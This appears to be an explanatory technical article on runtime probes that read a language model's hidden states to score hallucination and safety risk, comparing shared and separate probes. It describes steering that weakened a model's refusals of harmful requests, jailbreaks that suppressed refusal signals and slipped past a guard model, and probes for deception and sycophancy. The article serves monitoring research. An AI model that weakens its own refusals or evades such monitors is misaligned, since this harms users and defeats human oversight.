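# Using hidden-state probes to predict hallucination risk and safety risk in the same runtime monitor

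## What a joint monitor reads and what it reports

A joint monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a large language model and scores the model's text for two risks as the model writes it. One score estimates the risk that the text is false, fabricated or unsupported (hallucination risk). The other estimates the risk that it contains something a stated policy classes as harmful (safety risk). The monitor derives both scores from numbers that the language model already computes to choose its next word. The fullest published example is SingProbe, an open system from the Chinese financial-technology company Ant Group. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the company's Sing Team AI Security Lab, describes the system.

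### From a token to a score

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or sometimes a single letter. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and adds information about the token's position (Preiß, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, 2025). These lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which mixes in information from the surrounding text. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

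A hidden state is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so each token produces about 131,000 numbers. Each hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so a monitor can read it immediately, without waiting for the sentence to end.

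A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and returns a score. The simplest kind is linear. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, write it as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

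Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and a hallucination probe had weights w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and bias b = −0.6. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.6. Adding the bias gives 1.0, and the sigmoid function converts this to a score of about 0.73. A safety probe reads the same three numbers but has weights (−1.0, 1.0, 0.2) and bias −0.9. Its sum, including the bias, is −2.0, which gives a score of about 0.12. For this token, the monitor therefore reports a fairly high hallucination risk and a low safety risk.

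To set the weights, a developer runs labelled texts through the language model, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The language model itself does not change.

Many probes are more elaborate than this. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) argue that a weighted sum misses nonlinear patterns in the hidden states, so they use a small neural network instead. CH-Wang and colleagues also built a probe that takes a weighted average of all the hidden states so far in the response, which matched or slightly beat the linear version at marking hallucinated words. SingProbe combines hidden states from three layers and returns ten scores at every token: eight for the intent of the user's query (seven kinds of harmful intent, plus "safe"), one for the safety of the response, and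 one for hallucination.

Azaria and Mitchell argue that a model needs some internal trace of whether the last statement was true in order to predict the following text well. A model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue by calling this an old misconception, whereas a model that has written the correct version is more likely to move on to the other planets. This argument makes a truth signal in the hidden states plausible, but a particular probe may instead have found something that tends to accompany that signal.

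The same paper explains why a model with such a trace would still write falsehoods. The model fixes each token before generating the rest of the sentence. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is a natural choice, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. Few correct endings remain after that word, and GPT-4 finished the sentence with "dwarf planet", although Pluto is the second largest dwarf planet.

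### False text and harmful text

Falsehood and harm are separate properties, and a response can have either one without the other.

| | Harmful under the policy | Harmless under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| False | A painkiller dose several times the safe maximum | "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" |
| True | Working instructions for breaking into a company's network | "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" |

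The two harmless sentences come from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset. A perfect hallucination detector would pass the break-in instructions because they are accurate, and a perfect safety classifier would pass the mistake about hydrogen because it is harmless. This is the basic reason to report two scores instead of a single "bad text" score.

Wrong dosage advice is the clearest example of a hallucination that is also a safety risk, because the statement is false and someone who acts on it may be hurt. Defamation is another example. Preiß recalls that ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian politician, had served time in prison for bribery.

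However, the "harmful" column depends on what the policy covers. SingProbe's seven risk categories for queries range from sexual content to animal abuse and don't include medical error. The Ant Group team built a separate variant for medical use, SingProbe-Med, whose risk categories include an incorrect dose, frequency, duration or instruction for use. A builder who wants the safety score to rise in response to a wrong dose has to include dosage in both the policy and the training labels, because otherwise only the hallucination score can be expected to rise.

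### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word for at least three different faults, and a probe learns whichever one its labels describe.

In the narrowest usage, a hallucination is a statement that is not supported by a source the user has supplied, such as an article to summarise. CH-Wang and colleagues call the hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In one of their examples of an intrinsic hallucination, the supplied text gives "turkey" as the bowling term for three consecutive strikes, but the model tells the user that a turkey takes four. An extrinsic hallucination can be true. If an article mentions a Nubian goat and the summary adds that this is a British breed, the addition is an extrinsic hallucination, even though the breed is British.

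In some of their test data, they altered the supplied text to describe Elvis Presley as one of the least well-known musicians of his century, and kept a response that called him one of the most famous. The response is correct about Elvis but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. People also find it hard to decide what a source supports, and the annotators reached only moderate agreement on which responses contained a hallucination.

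Azaria and Mitchell ignore the source and ask whether a statement is true of the world. The sentence about Elvis counts as true by that standard. Their human judges agreed on almost 98% of the sentences they checked, but they all marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which Azaria and Mitchell note is true in winter.

The loosest usage of "hallucination" counts any wrong answer. In SingProbe's tests on text the monitored model was generating, a second language model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked the wrong ones as hallucinated. The test sets included the mathematics collections GSM8K and MATH-500, so an arithmetic slip counted as a hallucination even though the model had invented nothing. SingProbe's training labels are just as broad, with incorrect, fabricated and unsupported answers in one class and correct answers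 and honest refusals in the other. An operator cannot tell from such a monitor's high hallucination score whether the model misread a document, made up a fact or got a sum wrong.

### Guard models and checks on finished text

The usual way to catch harmful text is a guard model, a separate language model such as Llama Guard or WildGuard that classifies a prompt or response as safe or unsafe. Typically, one guard model checks the prompt before the main model receives it, and another checks the response before the user sees it. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) calculate the total delay as the time taken by both guard models and the main model, plus the network time for reaching two outside services. They cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. A probe runs while the main model is generating, so the total delay is roughly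 that of whichever takes longer. In their trials, the probe took less than a millisecond and generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

A guard can check a response while it is being generated. *FreoStream* (2026) defines a streaming guardrail as one that gives a verdict on each token as it appears and either lets generation continue or blocks it. Some guard models, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, work this way, but they require a second model to process every token. A joint monitor also gives a verdict on each token, but it doesn't need that second model because it reads hidden states the generating model has already computed. The SingProbe team measured an increase of less than 0.5% in the delay between tokens.

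Traditional hallucination checks mostly run after the answer is finished. A system can look up the claims in an outside source, or it can estimate how uncertain the model was, such as by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Liang and Wang, like Preiß, object that lookups are only as good as the available sources and that uncertainty measures fail when the model is confidently wrong. However, a check on finished text can use evidence that the model never had, which a probe on the model's hidden states cannot do.

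*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) lists several limits of probes that apply to the joint monitor. A probe works with only one language model, cannot screen a prompt before that model starts to process it, and cannot protect closed models that customers reach only through a company's interface. These limits help the paper's case for a standalone guard, but they follow directly from how probes work. CH-Wang and colleagues, who favour probes, acknowledge the limit on closed models.

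### How evaluators measure a monitor

Most published results come from teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the language model an existing response, often written by another model, and reads the hidden states as the model processes it. This is convenient because existing datasets have labels. In free generation, the monitored model writes its own response while the probe scores it. Deployed monitors work this way, but the new text has no labels, so evaluators need people or other models to judge it.

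A probe scores each token, while most labels apply to a whole response. Max-pooling uses the highest token score as the response's score. If four tokens score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the response scores 0.9. This suits a risk that shows up in a single phrase. However, one spuriously high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer response has more tokens that could produce one.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a hallucinated response, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but running a detector requires choosing one. Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on 245 sentences that one of their language models had written. For the best layer,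 the probe had an AUC of 0.76 but classified only 64% of the sentences correctly at the obvious threshold of 0.5. They then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (the share of truly positive cases that the monitor flags). It depends on a threshold, and it also depends strongly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly positive. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless or correct cases that the monitor flags.

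The F1 of a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe responses and has a 1% false-positive rate depends on how many responses are unsafe. If 500 of 1,000 responses are unsafe, it raises 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for an F1 of 0.94. If only 20 are unsafe, it raises 18 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, and F1 drops to 0.75. In a free-generation test on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless prompts that contain alarming words, SingProbe's monitor reached an accuracy of 98.7% but an F1 of only 0.54, measured against the majority vote of three other detectors. The team attributes such modest F1 values mainly to the small number of unsafe responses.

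A high base rate raises the F1 score that a detector can get by guessing. CH-Wang and colleagues included a baseline that flags responses at random, with the flagging rate tuned for the best F1. It scored 0.79 on a dialogue task where 70% of the responses contained a hallucination, and 0.43 on a summarisation task where 28% did. Readers therefore need the base rate to tell whether an F1 of 0.8 is a respectable result or barely better than random flagging.

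### From SAPLMA to SingProbe

In a paper first posted in April 2023, Azaria and Mitchell described SAPLMA, a probe that uses a small neural network to estimate from a single hidden layer whether a sentence is true. They assembled 6,084 short true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not rely on facts it had learned about the test topic. Average accuracy was 71% with one language model and 83% with the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the weaker model directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

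As a control, the authors also trained the probe on shuffled labels. It fitted only 62.5% of that training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not succeeding by memorising. On the 245 model-written sentences, the best layer moved from the 20th to the 28th, and the authors said they had no good explanation for the change.

CH-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to grounded generation, where the model has to stick to a supplied source. They probed a Llama 2 model as it summarised news, answered in a conversation and described restaurants from a list of attributes. The best probe reached F1 scores of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on these tasks, compared with 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 for an expert human annotator. But the probes transferred badly. One trained on the model's own summarisation errors scored 0.17 on errors that people had written into reference summaries, and probes trained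 on one task did poorly on the others. CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether any hallucination signal is consistent across tasks. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) lists work on hallucination probes from every year since.

Probes for harmful content developed separately. Khatri and colleagues trace them to work by Zou and others in 2023, which found that safety concepts correspond to linear directions in hidden states, a pattern a weighted sum can detect. ShieldHead later attached a classifier to the model's final hidden state during generation. Industrial versions followed, including Alibaba's Kelp and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. Khatri and colleagues' probe, from September 2026, classifies only prompts and reaches an F1 of 99% on the WildJailbreak dataset and 83% to 84% on two others. For the 99% result, they left out WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, which disguise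 harmful requests.

In August 2026, SingProbe combined safety and hallucination detection by training a single probe for query intent, response safety and hallucination. Kelp and Constitutional Classifiers++ target response safety, and SAPLMA targets truth. Ant Group released versions of SingProbe for 29 open models, including models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The accuracy figures in the SingProbe report come from Ant Group itself.

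## Whether to use one probe or two

A monitor can produce hallucination and safety scores with a separate probe for each, or with a single probe that returns both. Single-probe designs differ in how much of the computation between the hidden states and the output the two scores share. The choice between one probe and two affects accuracy, maintenance and how much an operator can learn from an alarm much more than it affects running cost.

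### What the two scores can share

A monitor can use two independent probes that share only the language model's hidden states as input. Each probe can have the layers, size and training data that suit its task, and if the safety policy changes, only the safety probe needs retraining. But the builder must train, test and deploy two probes for every language model, and neither probe benefits from the other's labels.

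The scores can also share the probe's inner layers. In the design described in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, an attention block combines the hidden states, and a linear classifier turns the block's output into all ten scores. Leaving out the eight query scores, the calculation has this form:

z = g(h)

hallucination score = w₁ · z + b₁

safety score = w₂ · z + b₂

Here h stands for the hidden states, g for the shared inner layers and z for their output. Training fits g to both sets of labels, while each score has its own weights and bias.

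The main argument for this design is that labels are scarce. If some feature of the hidden states helps predict both risks, g can learn it from both datasets. The builder also has only one component to deploy. The main argument against it is that g has limited capacity, so training may improve one score while worsening the other. Retraining also changes both scores, so a builder who adds a new category of harmful content has to recheck the hallucination threshold.

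A purely linear probe has no inner layers that two tasks could share, so combining a linear hallucination probe with a linear safety probe doesn't change what either one predicts. Even if a builder puts their weights in one table and trains them on the sum of the two losses, each loss depends only on its own probe's weights, so the sum is smallest at the same weights that separate training would find.

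Finally, the monitor could return a single score for the risk that something is wrong with the text. This design is the simplest to operate because it has one threshold and one kind of alarm, but good performance on the more common risk can hide failures on the rarer one. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 responses contain a hallucination and another 10 contain harmful content. A detector that catches 900 of the hallucinations and none of the harmful responses is useless as a safety monitor, yet its recall across all the bad responses is 89%. Separate scores reveal the failure, and an operator who prefers a single alarm can still raise one whenever either score crosses its threshold.

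### What a second probe would cost

The measurements in the *SingProbe Technical Report* give little support for combining the probes to gain speed. Ant Group's team ran the shared probe on Ling-3.0-flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, with 8,192-token prompts and 1,024-token replies. They varied the number of simultaneous requests from 1 to 32 and repeated each measurement over eight rounds, comparing the model with and without the probe in the same round. The table gives the average increase and its standard deviation.

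| Simultaneous requests | Added time per generated token | Added time to first token when the probe also scores the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18% ± 0.15 | 0.89% ± 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.33% ± 0.12 | 2.25% ± 4.86 |
| 4 | 0.30% ± 0.12 | 1.85% ± 7.77 |
| 8 | 0.26% ± 0.09 | 1.01% ± 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.42% ± 0.09 | 0.86% ± 1.15 |
| 32 | 0.45% ± 0.18 | 1.34% ± 0.37 |

Scoring the prompt delays the first token by about 1% to 2%, although the results for two and four requests are too noisy to be reliable. A probe that runs only during generation shouldn't delay the first token, and the team found no systematic delay. They also concluded that the overhead doesn't grow with load. However, the average increase in time per token drifts upwards from 0.18% to 0.45%, so an operator who serves hundreds of requests at once should repeat the measurement.

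The team timed only the shared probe, but doubling its figures gives a rough estimate for two probes of the same size, which would add at most about 0.9% to the time per token. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a reply of 1,024 tokens takes about 20.5 seconds. One probe would add 0.09 seconds to this and two would add 0.18. The true figure for two could be lower, because they could share the work of collecting the hidden states, or somewhat higher if two small components run less efficiently than one. Also, only the safety probe would need to run on the user's prompt, since there is little point in checking that for hallucinations.

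A second probe also adds little memory. SingProbe's probes range from 2.23 million parameters, for a model with 0.6 billion, to 12.06 million, for models with 753 billion. The probe for Ling-3.0-flash has 5.18 million parameters, about 0.004% of the model's size, and a second would bring the total to about 0.008%. A guard model with 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, is about 1,500 times as large as one such probe and about 770 times as large as two. Resource use is therefore a weak reason to choose one probe over two, though it is a good reason to choose either over a guard model.

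SingProbe-Med, the medical variant, also suggests that extra signals add little computing time. It computes four signals at every token: whether medical intervention is applicable, whether the response as a whole is heading towards harm, whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens, and whether an error has just become confirmable. Computing all four took about 0.02 milliseconds per token. The team estimates that this adds 0.06 seconds, or about 0.16%, to an average request of 37.3 seconds. They got this estimate by adding up measured components and did not time complete requests with the signals switched on.

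### How other monitors cover several risks

Some monitors that cover more than one risk apply the same method to each risk but share nothing else. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi et al., 2025) uses one procedure to detect both hallucinations and out-of-distribution input, meaning questions from a different domain than the reference data. It stacks the hidden states of the most recent tokens into a matrix and calculates how the matrix's variation is spread across directions. From this it derives 22 statistics, including how closely the spread resembles that of random noise. A small recurrent network then processes the statistics in sequence and returns a single score for normal or abnormal behaviour.

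Ettori and colleagues evaluated the detection of hallucination and out-of-distribution input separately, on different datasets. With the best type of recurrent network, the AUC across seven models ranged from 0.824 to 0.941 for hallucination and from 0.855 to 0.958 for out-of-distribution input. They expect both faults to make the hidden states look more like noise, so an operator could not tell from a high score alone which fault had occurred.

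Their hallucination data may also make the two tasks more alike than they would be in practice. For each passage, they asked the model the matching question and an unrelated question written by another model. They treated answers to the matching question as factual and answers to the unrelated one as hallucinated, and had a larger model check the answers. A detector could do well on this data partly by recognising that a question doesn't fit its passage, which is similar to recognising unfamiliar input.

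*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) trains separate probes for three behaviours of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). The probes share the model's hidden states and a training procedure, but no trained weights. A user can paste a conversation into the accompanying interface and score every token with any of the probes. The exported files for each behaviour, which include five probes and several steering directions, take up about half a megabyte.

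Bajwa and Poesio's results show that using the same probe design for different tasks might reduce performance. In cross-validation on the training data, the best of 32 layers was layer 12 for deception, layer 20 for high-stakes situations and layer 19 for sycophancy. The best way to combine information from different tokens also varied. On new data, averaging over tokens worked best for deception and high-stakes situations, with AUCs of 0.722 and 0.774, while using only the last token worked best for sycophancy, with an AUC of 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the sycophancy result to their data, in which sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the final word.

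A shared probe can avoid part of this problem. SingProbe reads three layers instead of one, and it can combine each kind of token score differently even though the scores share inner layers. In tests, it averaged the query scores over the response but used max-pooling for response safety and hallucination.

IBM's Granite Guardian is a guard model that checks for both harm and groundedness, meaning whether supplied text supports an answer. It reads text and does not use the monitored model's hidden states.

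### Steering towards truth can weaken refusals

One argument for sharing inner layers is that truthfulness and safety may be connected inside the language model. The most direct evidence comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025), a study of steering. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a chosen list of numbers to it. The list is called a direction because adding it moves the hidden state a certain way.

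Inference-time intervention (ITI) and TruthX are two existing methods for making models more truthful. ITI adjusts selected attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. TruthX learns a "truthful" direction and applies it during generation. Both methods made Llama-3-8B-Instruct more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests from two collections, AdvBench and StrongReject.

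To test whether a single direction could produce the same effect, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a very small add-on to the model on incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions, restricting its effect to one direction. Adding this direction pushed the model towards false answers, and subtracting it pushed the model towards true ones. They then varied the strength and measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful prompts that led to outputs classified as unsafe by the guard model Llama Guard 3.

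| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench attack success | StrongReject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (towards falsehood) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At full strength, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, while the model went from refusing almost every harmful request to complying with most of them. At a steering strength of −1, the model was slightly less accurate than without steering, and at −2, accuracy and refusals both changed little. Most of the drop in refusals occurred between −2 and −4.

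Strong steering in any direction may cause part of this damage. Asked for a computer virus, the steered model in one case began "I'm't excited to talk about a virus" and then gave instructions. The opening looks like a garbled version of the usual refusal. Steering the model with random directions of the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to truthfulness.

The team also applied ITI to three Llama 2 chat models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). Attack success was 26.0%, 8.9% and 20.6% respectively on AdvBench, and 13.7%, 23.6% and 8.3% on StrongReject. They interpreted these results as the same trend at larger scale. But the table omits the unsteered models' rates, so it doesn't show how much ITI raised attack success. The rates also neither rise nor fall consistently with model size.

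Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to an overlap between the attention heads involved in hallucination and those involved in refusal. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer fell. They counted a head as a hallucination head if the probability of the incorrect answer fell more. They found refusal heads in a similar way, by comparing refusals with harmful replies. Some heads belonged to both groups, and switching off the top 20 of these raised the attack success rate. This confirms that the heads matter for refusal, but the team had selected them partly for that reason. It is weaker evidence that refusal and hallucination depend on the same information.

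Their proposed remedy suggests that the information is at least partly separable. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the heads' activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept the features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. Then they fine-tuned the model on common-sense questions and removed the part of each update that would have altered those features.

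Ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of small add-on raised AdvBench attack success from 0.77% to 2.88%. Fine-tuning with the refusal features protected gave an attack success rate of 0.58% and slightly higher accuracy on the common-sense questions, at 82.7% compared with 80.8%. Protecting randomly chosen features gave an attack success rate of 3.08%, so the benefit depended on which features were protected. A single head can carry several features, but a probe that reads hidden states may still be able to tell them apart.

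### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

The trade-off concerns refusal, which is not quite what a safety score should measure, because a model can refuse a harmless request or comply with a harmful one. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B represent harmfulness and refusal differently.

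They compared hidden states at two points in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after it. Removing the formatting tokens reduced the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the models refused from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% for Qwen2.

The researchers then calculated the average hidden state for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted, and compared the requests that the model handled wrongly with these averages. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled the refused harmful ones, so the hidden states there were grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the end of the formatting tokens, the same requests resembled the accepted harmless ones, so the hidden states there were grouped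 by whether the model was about to refuse or accept. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled the accepted harmless ones at the end of the instruction and the refused harmful ones at the end of the formatting tokens.

Zhao and colleagues obtained a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average hidden state of harmless instructions from that of harmful ones, measured at the last token of the instruction. They obtained a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted instructions, measured at the last formatting token. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they were nearly unrelated. For comparison, the hidden states of refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

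Steering with either direction could make the models refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%. To separate their effects, the team appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and required the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that it makes the model more likely to refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

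The distinction between the harmfulness and refusal signals matters most for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the hidden states still resembled those of harmful requests. A probe trained to predict refusal would miss these cases. Zhao and colleagues built a simple prompt classifier from the harmfulness signal, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It caught between 41.6% and 75.0% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 0% to 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But on Qwen2, it caught 53.5% of jailbreaks based on prompt templates, whereas Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

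The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did. "Safety" therefore covers several signals even before the model starts its response. A response-safety score has to capture a different signal, which is whether the text the model has written is harmful. The finding that truthfulness interacts with refusal is only weak evidence of how truthfulness relates to that score.

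### Why related signals don't settle the matter

Even a close relationship between hallucination and safety signals would not show that joint training helps. If a hidden state had only two numbers, one indicating hallucination and the other harm, the two directions would be at right angles. A shared inner layer could pass both numbers on and support both scores perfectly, but the safety labels would provide no information about hallucination, so joint training would neither help nor hurt.

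If both scores depended on the same number in the inner layer, safety labels would help to train the hallucination score, which could be valuable if hallucination labels were scarce. But the two scores would rise and fall together, and the monitor could not distinguish a harmless mistake from accurate instructions for a crime. The scores could also share a number that raises one and lowers the other, because each score has its own weights and one of them could be negative. A trade-off between truthfulness and refusal therefore does not by itself prevent sharing.

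Joint training can also help when the two signals are unrelated. Accurate scores for both risks may depend on ignoring the same features, such as the topic or length of a response, and examples from both tasks could help the probe's inner layers learn to ignore them. But a shared probe can learn the wrong pattern even when the signals are related. If most hallucinated training examples are short answers to trivia questions and most unsafe ones are long sets of instructions, the inner layers may learn to recognise the type of text. Both scores would then look accurate on similar test data but fail on other kinds of text.

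Steering experiments are also limited as evidence about probes, because the direction that changes a model's output most is not always the one that detects a behaviour best. For high-stakes situations, Bajwa and Poesio compared a linear probe trained by logistic regression with a direction obtained by subtracting one class average from the other. When both averaged over tokens, logistic regression was the better detector on new conversations (AUC 0.774 versus 0.737). But at the highest steering strength, the difference of averages moved the model's judgement of the conversation about four times as far.

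The best layers for steering and detection also differed. For high-stakes situations and sycophancy, steering had the strongest effect at layers 6 to 10, while detection worked best at layers 20 and 19, respectively. The two ranges overlapped only for deception. The comparison of directions came out differently for sycophancy, where an average-based direction was best for detection and a logistic-regression direction with learned token weights was best for steering. The researchers caution that they never steered with the best sycophancy detector, so this reversal may partly reflect which directions they tested. In any case, an overlap under steering, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues found, may not appear in the layers or directions that a probe would use.

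A builder can test whether one probe or two works better by training the same probe design three times, once on hallucination labels, once on safety labels and once on both. The layers, the data for each task and the test sets should stay the same, and each version needs several runs with different random starting points, since small probes can vary from run to run. The builder can then compare each of the shared probe's scores with the score of the matching single-task probe, including on out-of-distribution data. It would also help to test a wider shared probe, because a shared probe that does worse may be too small for two tasks. The *SingProbe Technical Report* does not include this comparison between shared and single-task probes in its main text, so its results show that a shared probe can work but not that it works better than separate probes.

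Without that evidence, two probes on the same hidden states are the safer default. They add little computation, and the builder can update or replace either one without affecting the other. Hallucination detection also improved more than safety detection when Ant Group's team gave the probe additional layers, which is another reason to choose layers separately for each task. A builder who wants tasks to share the probe's inner layers could start with query intent and response safety, since both depend on the same policy, and keep hallucination separate until a test shows adding it helps.

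## Labelling the data and training the shared probe

Training a shared probe requires labels for both risks, a loss function for each task and a rule for balancing the losses. The *SingProbe Technical Report* covers all three but omits some settings needed to reproduce the probe, such as the size of the training set. Other teams have published different labels and losses, most of which would work for either separate probes or a shared one.

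### From three layers to ten scores

SingProbe reads three evenly spaced layers of the language model: one shallow, one in the middle and one deep. For each token, the probe joins the three hidden states into a single list. If each hidden state had 4,096 numbers, the list would have 12,288.

This list goes into the attention block, which computes three sets of numbers called queries (Q), keys (K) and values (V). The block compares the queries with the keys to get a set of weights, then uses these weights to average the values into an output, O. It then adds the queries to O and rescales the sum, written as Norm(Q + O). The linear classifier turns the result into the ten scores.

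It is unclear whether the attention block uses earlier tokens. The formula in the *SingProbe Technical Report* uses only the current token's hidden states, but the team elsewhere calls the probe a "temporal head", which suggests that it uses earlier tokens too. The difference matters to anyone writing their own version, because a probe that uses earlier tokens has to store data for each of them.

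Each query-intent category has its own yes-or-no score, since a request can be harmful in several ways at once. The team trains these scores with binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no labels. If the probe gives a probability p, the loss is −ln(p) when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. For a label of 1, the loss is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 at a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes add much more to the loss than confident correct answers.

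A query can't be both safe and harmful, so the team adds a penalty proportional to the "safe" probability multiplied by the highest harmful probability. Probabilities of 0.8 for "safe" and 0.7 for cybersecurity give a product of 0.56, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. The team applies no such penalty between response safety and hallucination, which makes sense because a response can be both harmful and false.

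### Safety labels

Publicly available safety datasets use different definitions of harmful content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, reports that the guard model WildGuard, for example, fits the Aegis dataset well but flags too much on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Merging such datasets without changing the labels would train the probe on contradictory examples.

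Ant Group's team therefore maps every dataset's labels onto a single taxonomy of risks, and a language model checks each mapped label against the team's definitions. If the label matches the model's judgment, the example goes into the training set. Ambiguous examples go into a pool of hard cases. Several open models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Kimi-K2.6, independently label these cases and the data that had no labels. The team checks whether the labels match across repeated answers from the same model and across different models. It discards an example if the models' labels differ on whether it is safe. If they differ only on the category of risk, the team keeps the example only after a further review.

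Discarding disputed examples makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes some of the borderline text that a monitor will have to classify in use. Qwen3Guard instead gives such text a third label, "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, one Qwen3Guard model had an F1 of 0.70 without this label. With the label, F1 was 0.80 when controversial prompts counted as safe and 0.68 when they counted as unsafe. On Aegis, F1 was 0.86 without the label, 0.91 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe, and 0.75 when they counted as safe. The extra label therefore helps only if the operator knows which policy applies.

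Public data also contains few examples of rare risks, so Ant Group's team generates more. For each category, a jailbreak model writes harmful prompts and a well-behaved model writes harmless prompts on the same topics. These contrastive pairs share much of their vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, a pair might be "How do I get into my neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password?" and "How do I stop my neighbour from getting into my Wi-Fi without the password?" A probe that relied only on vocabulary would score both prompts similarly and misclassify one of them.

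The team pairs harmful prompts with both harmful responses and refusals or safe alternatives, so the probe can't infer the safety of a response from the prompt alone. Harmless prompts get helpful responses. A language model that didn't help write the examples then labels them again, and the team removes any example whose new label differs from the intended one.

All the public data comes from official training splits, which keeps the official test examples out of training. However, if a benchmark supplies both training and test data, the probe still trains on text from the same source, so a good result on that benchmark is weaker evidence that the probe will work on unfamiliar text.

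### Hallucination labels

For the hallucination task, Ant Group's team uses the training splits of public factuality datasets. It defines hallucination broadly, labelling any wrong answer as positive but an honest refusal as negative. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes contrastive pairs and relabelling by several models only for the safety task.

This leaves more room for shortcuts. If most wrong answers in the training data contained dates and most correct ones didn't, a probe could reduce its loss by giving every date a high score. A contrastive pair for hallucination would be a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899". Azaria and Mitchell's swapped table values follow the same pattern. But edited errors may differ from the errors a model makes on its own, and CH-Wang and colleagues' probes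 transferred poorly between a model's errors and human-written ones.

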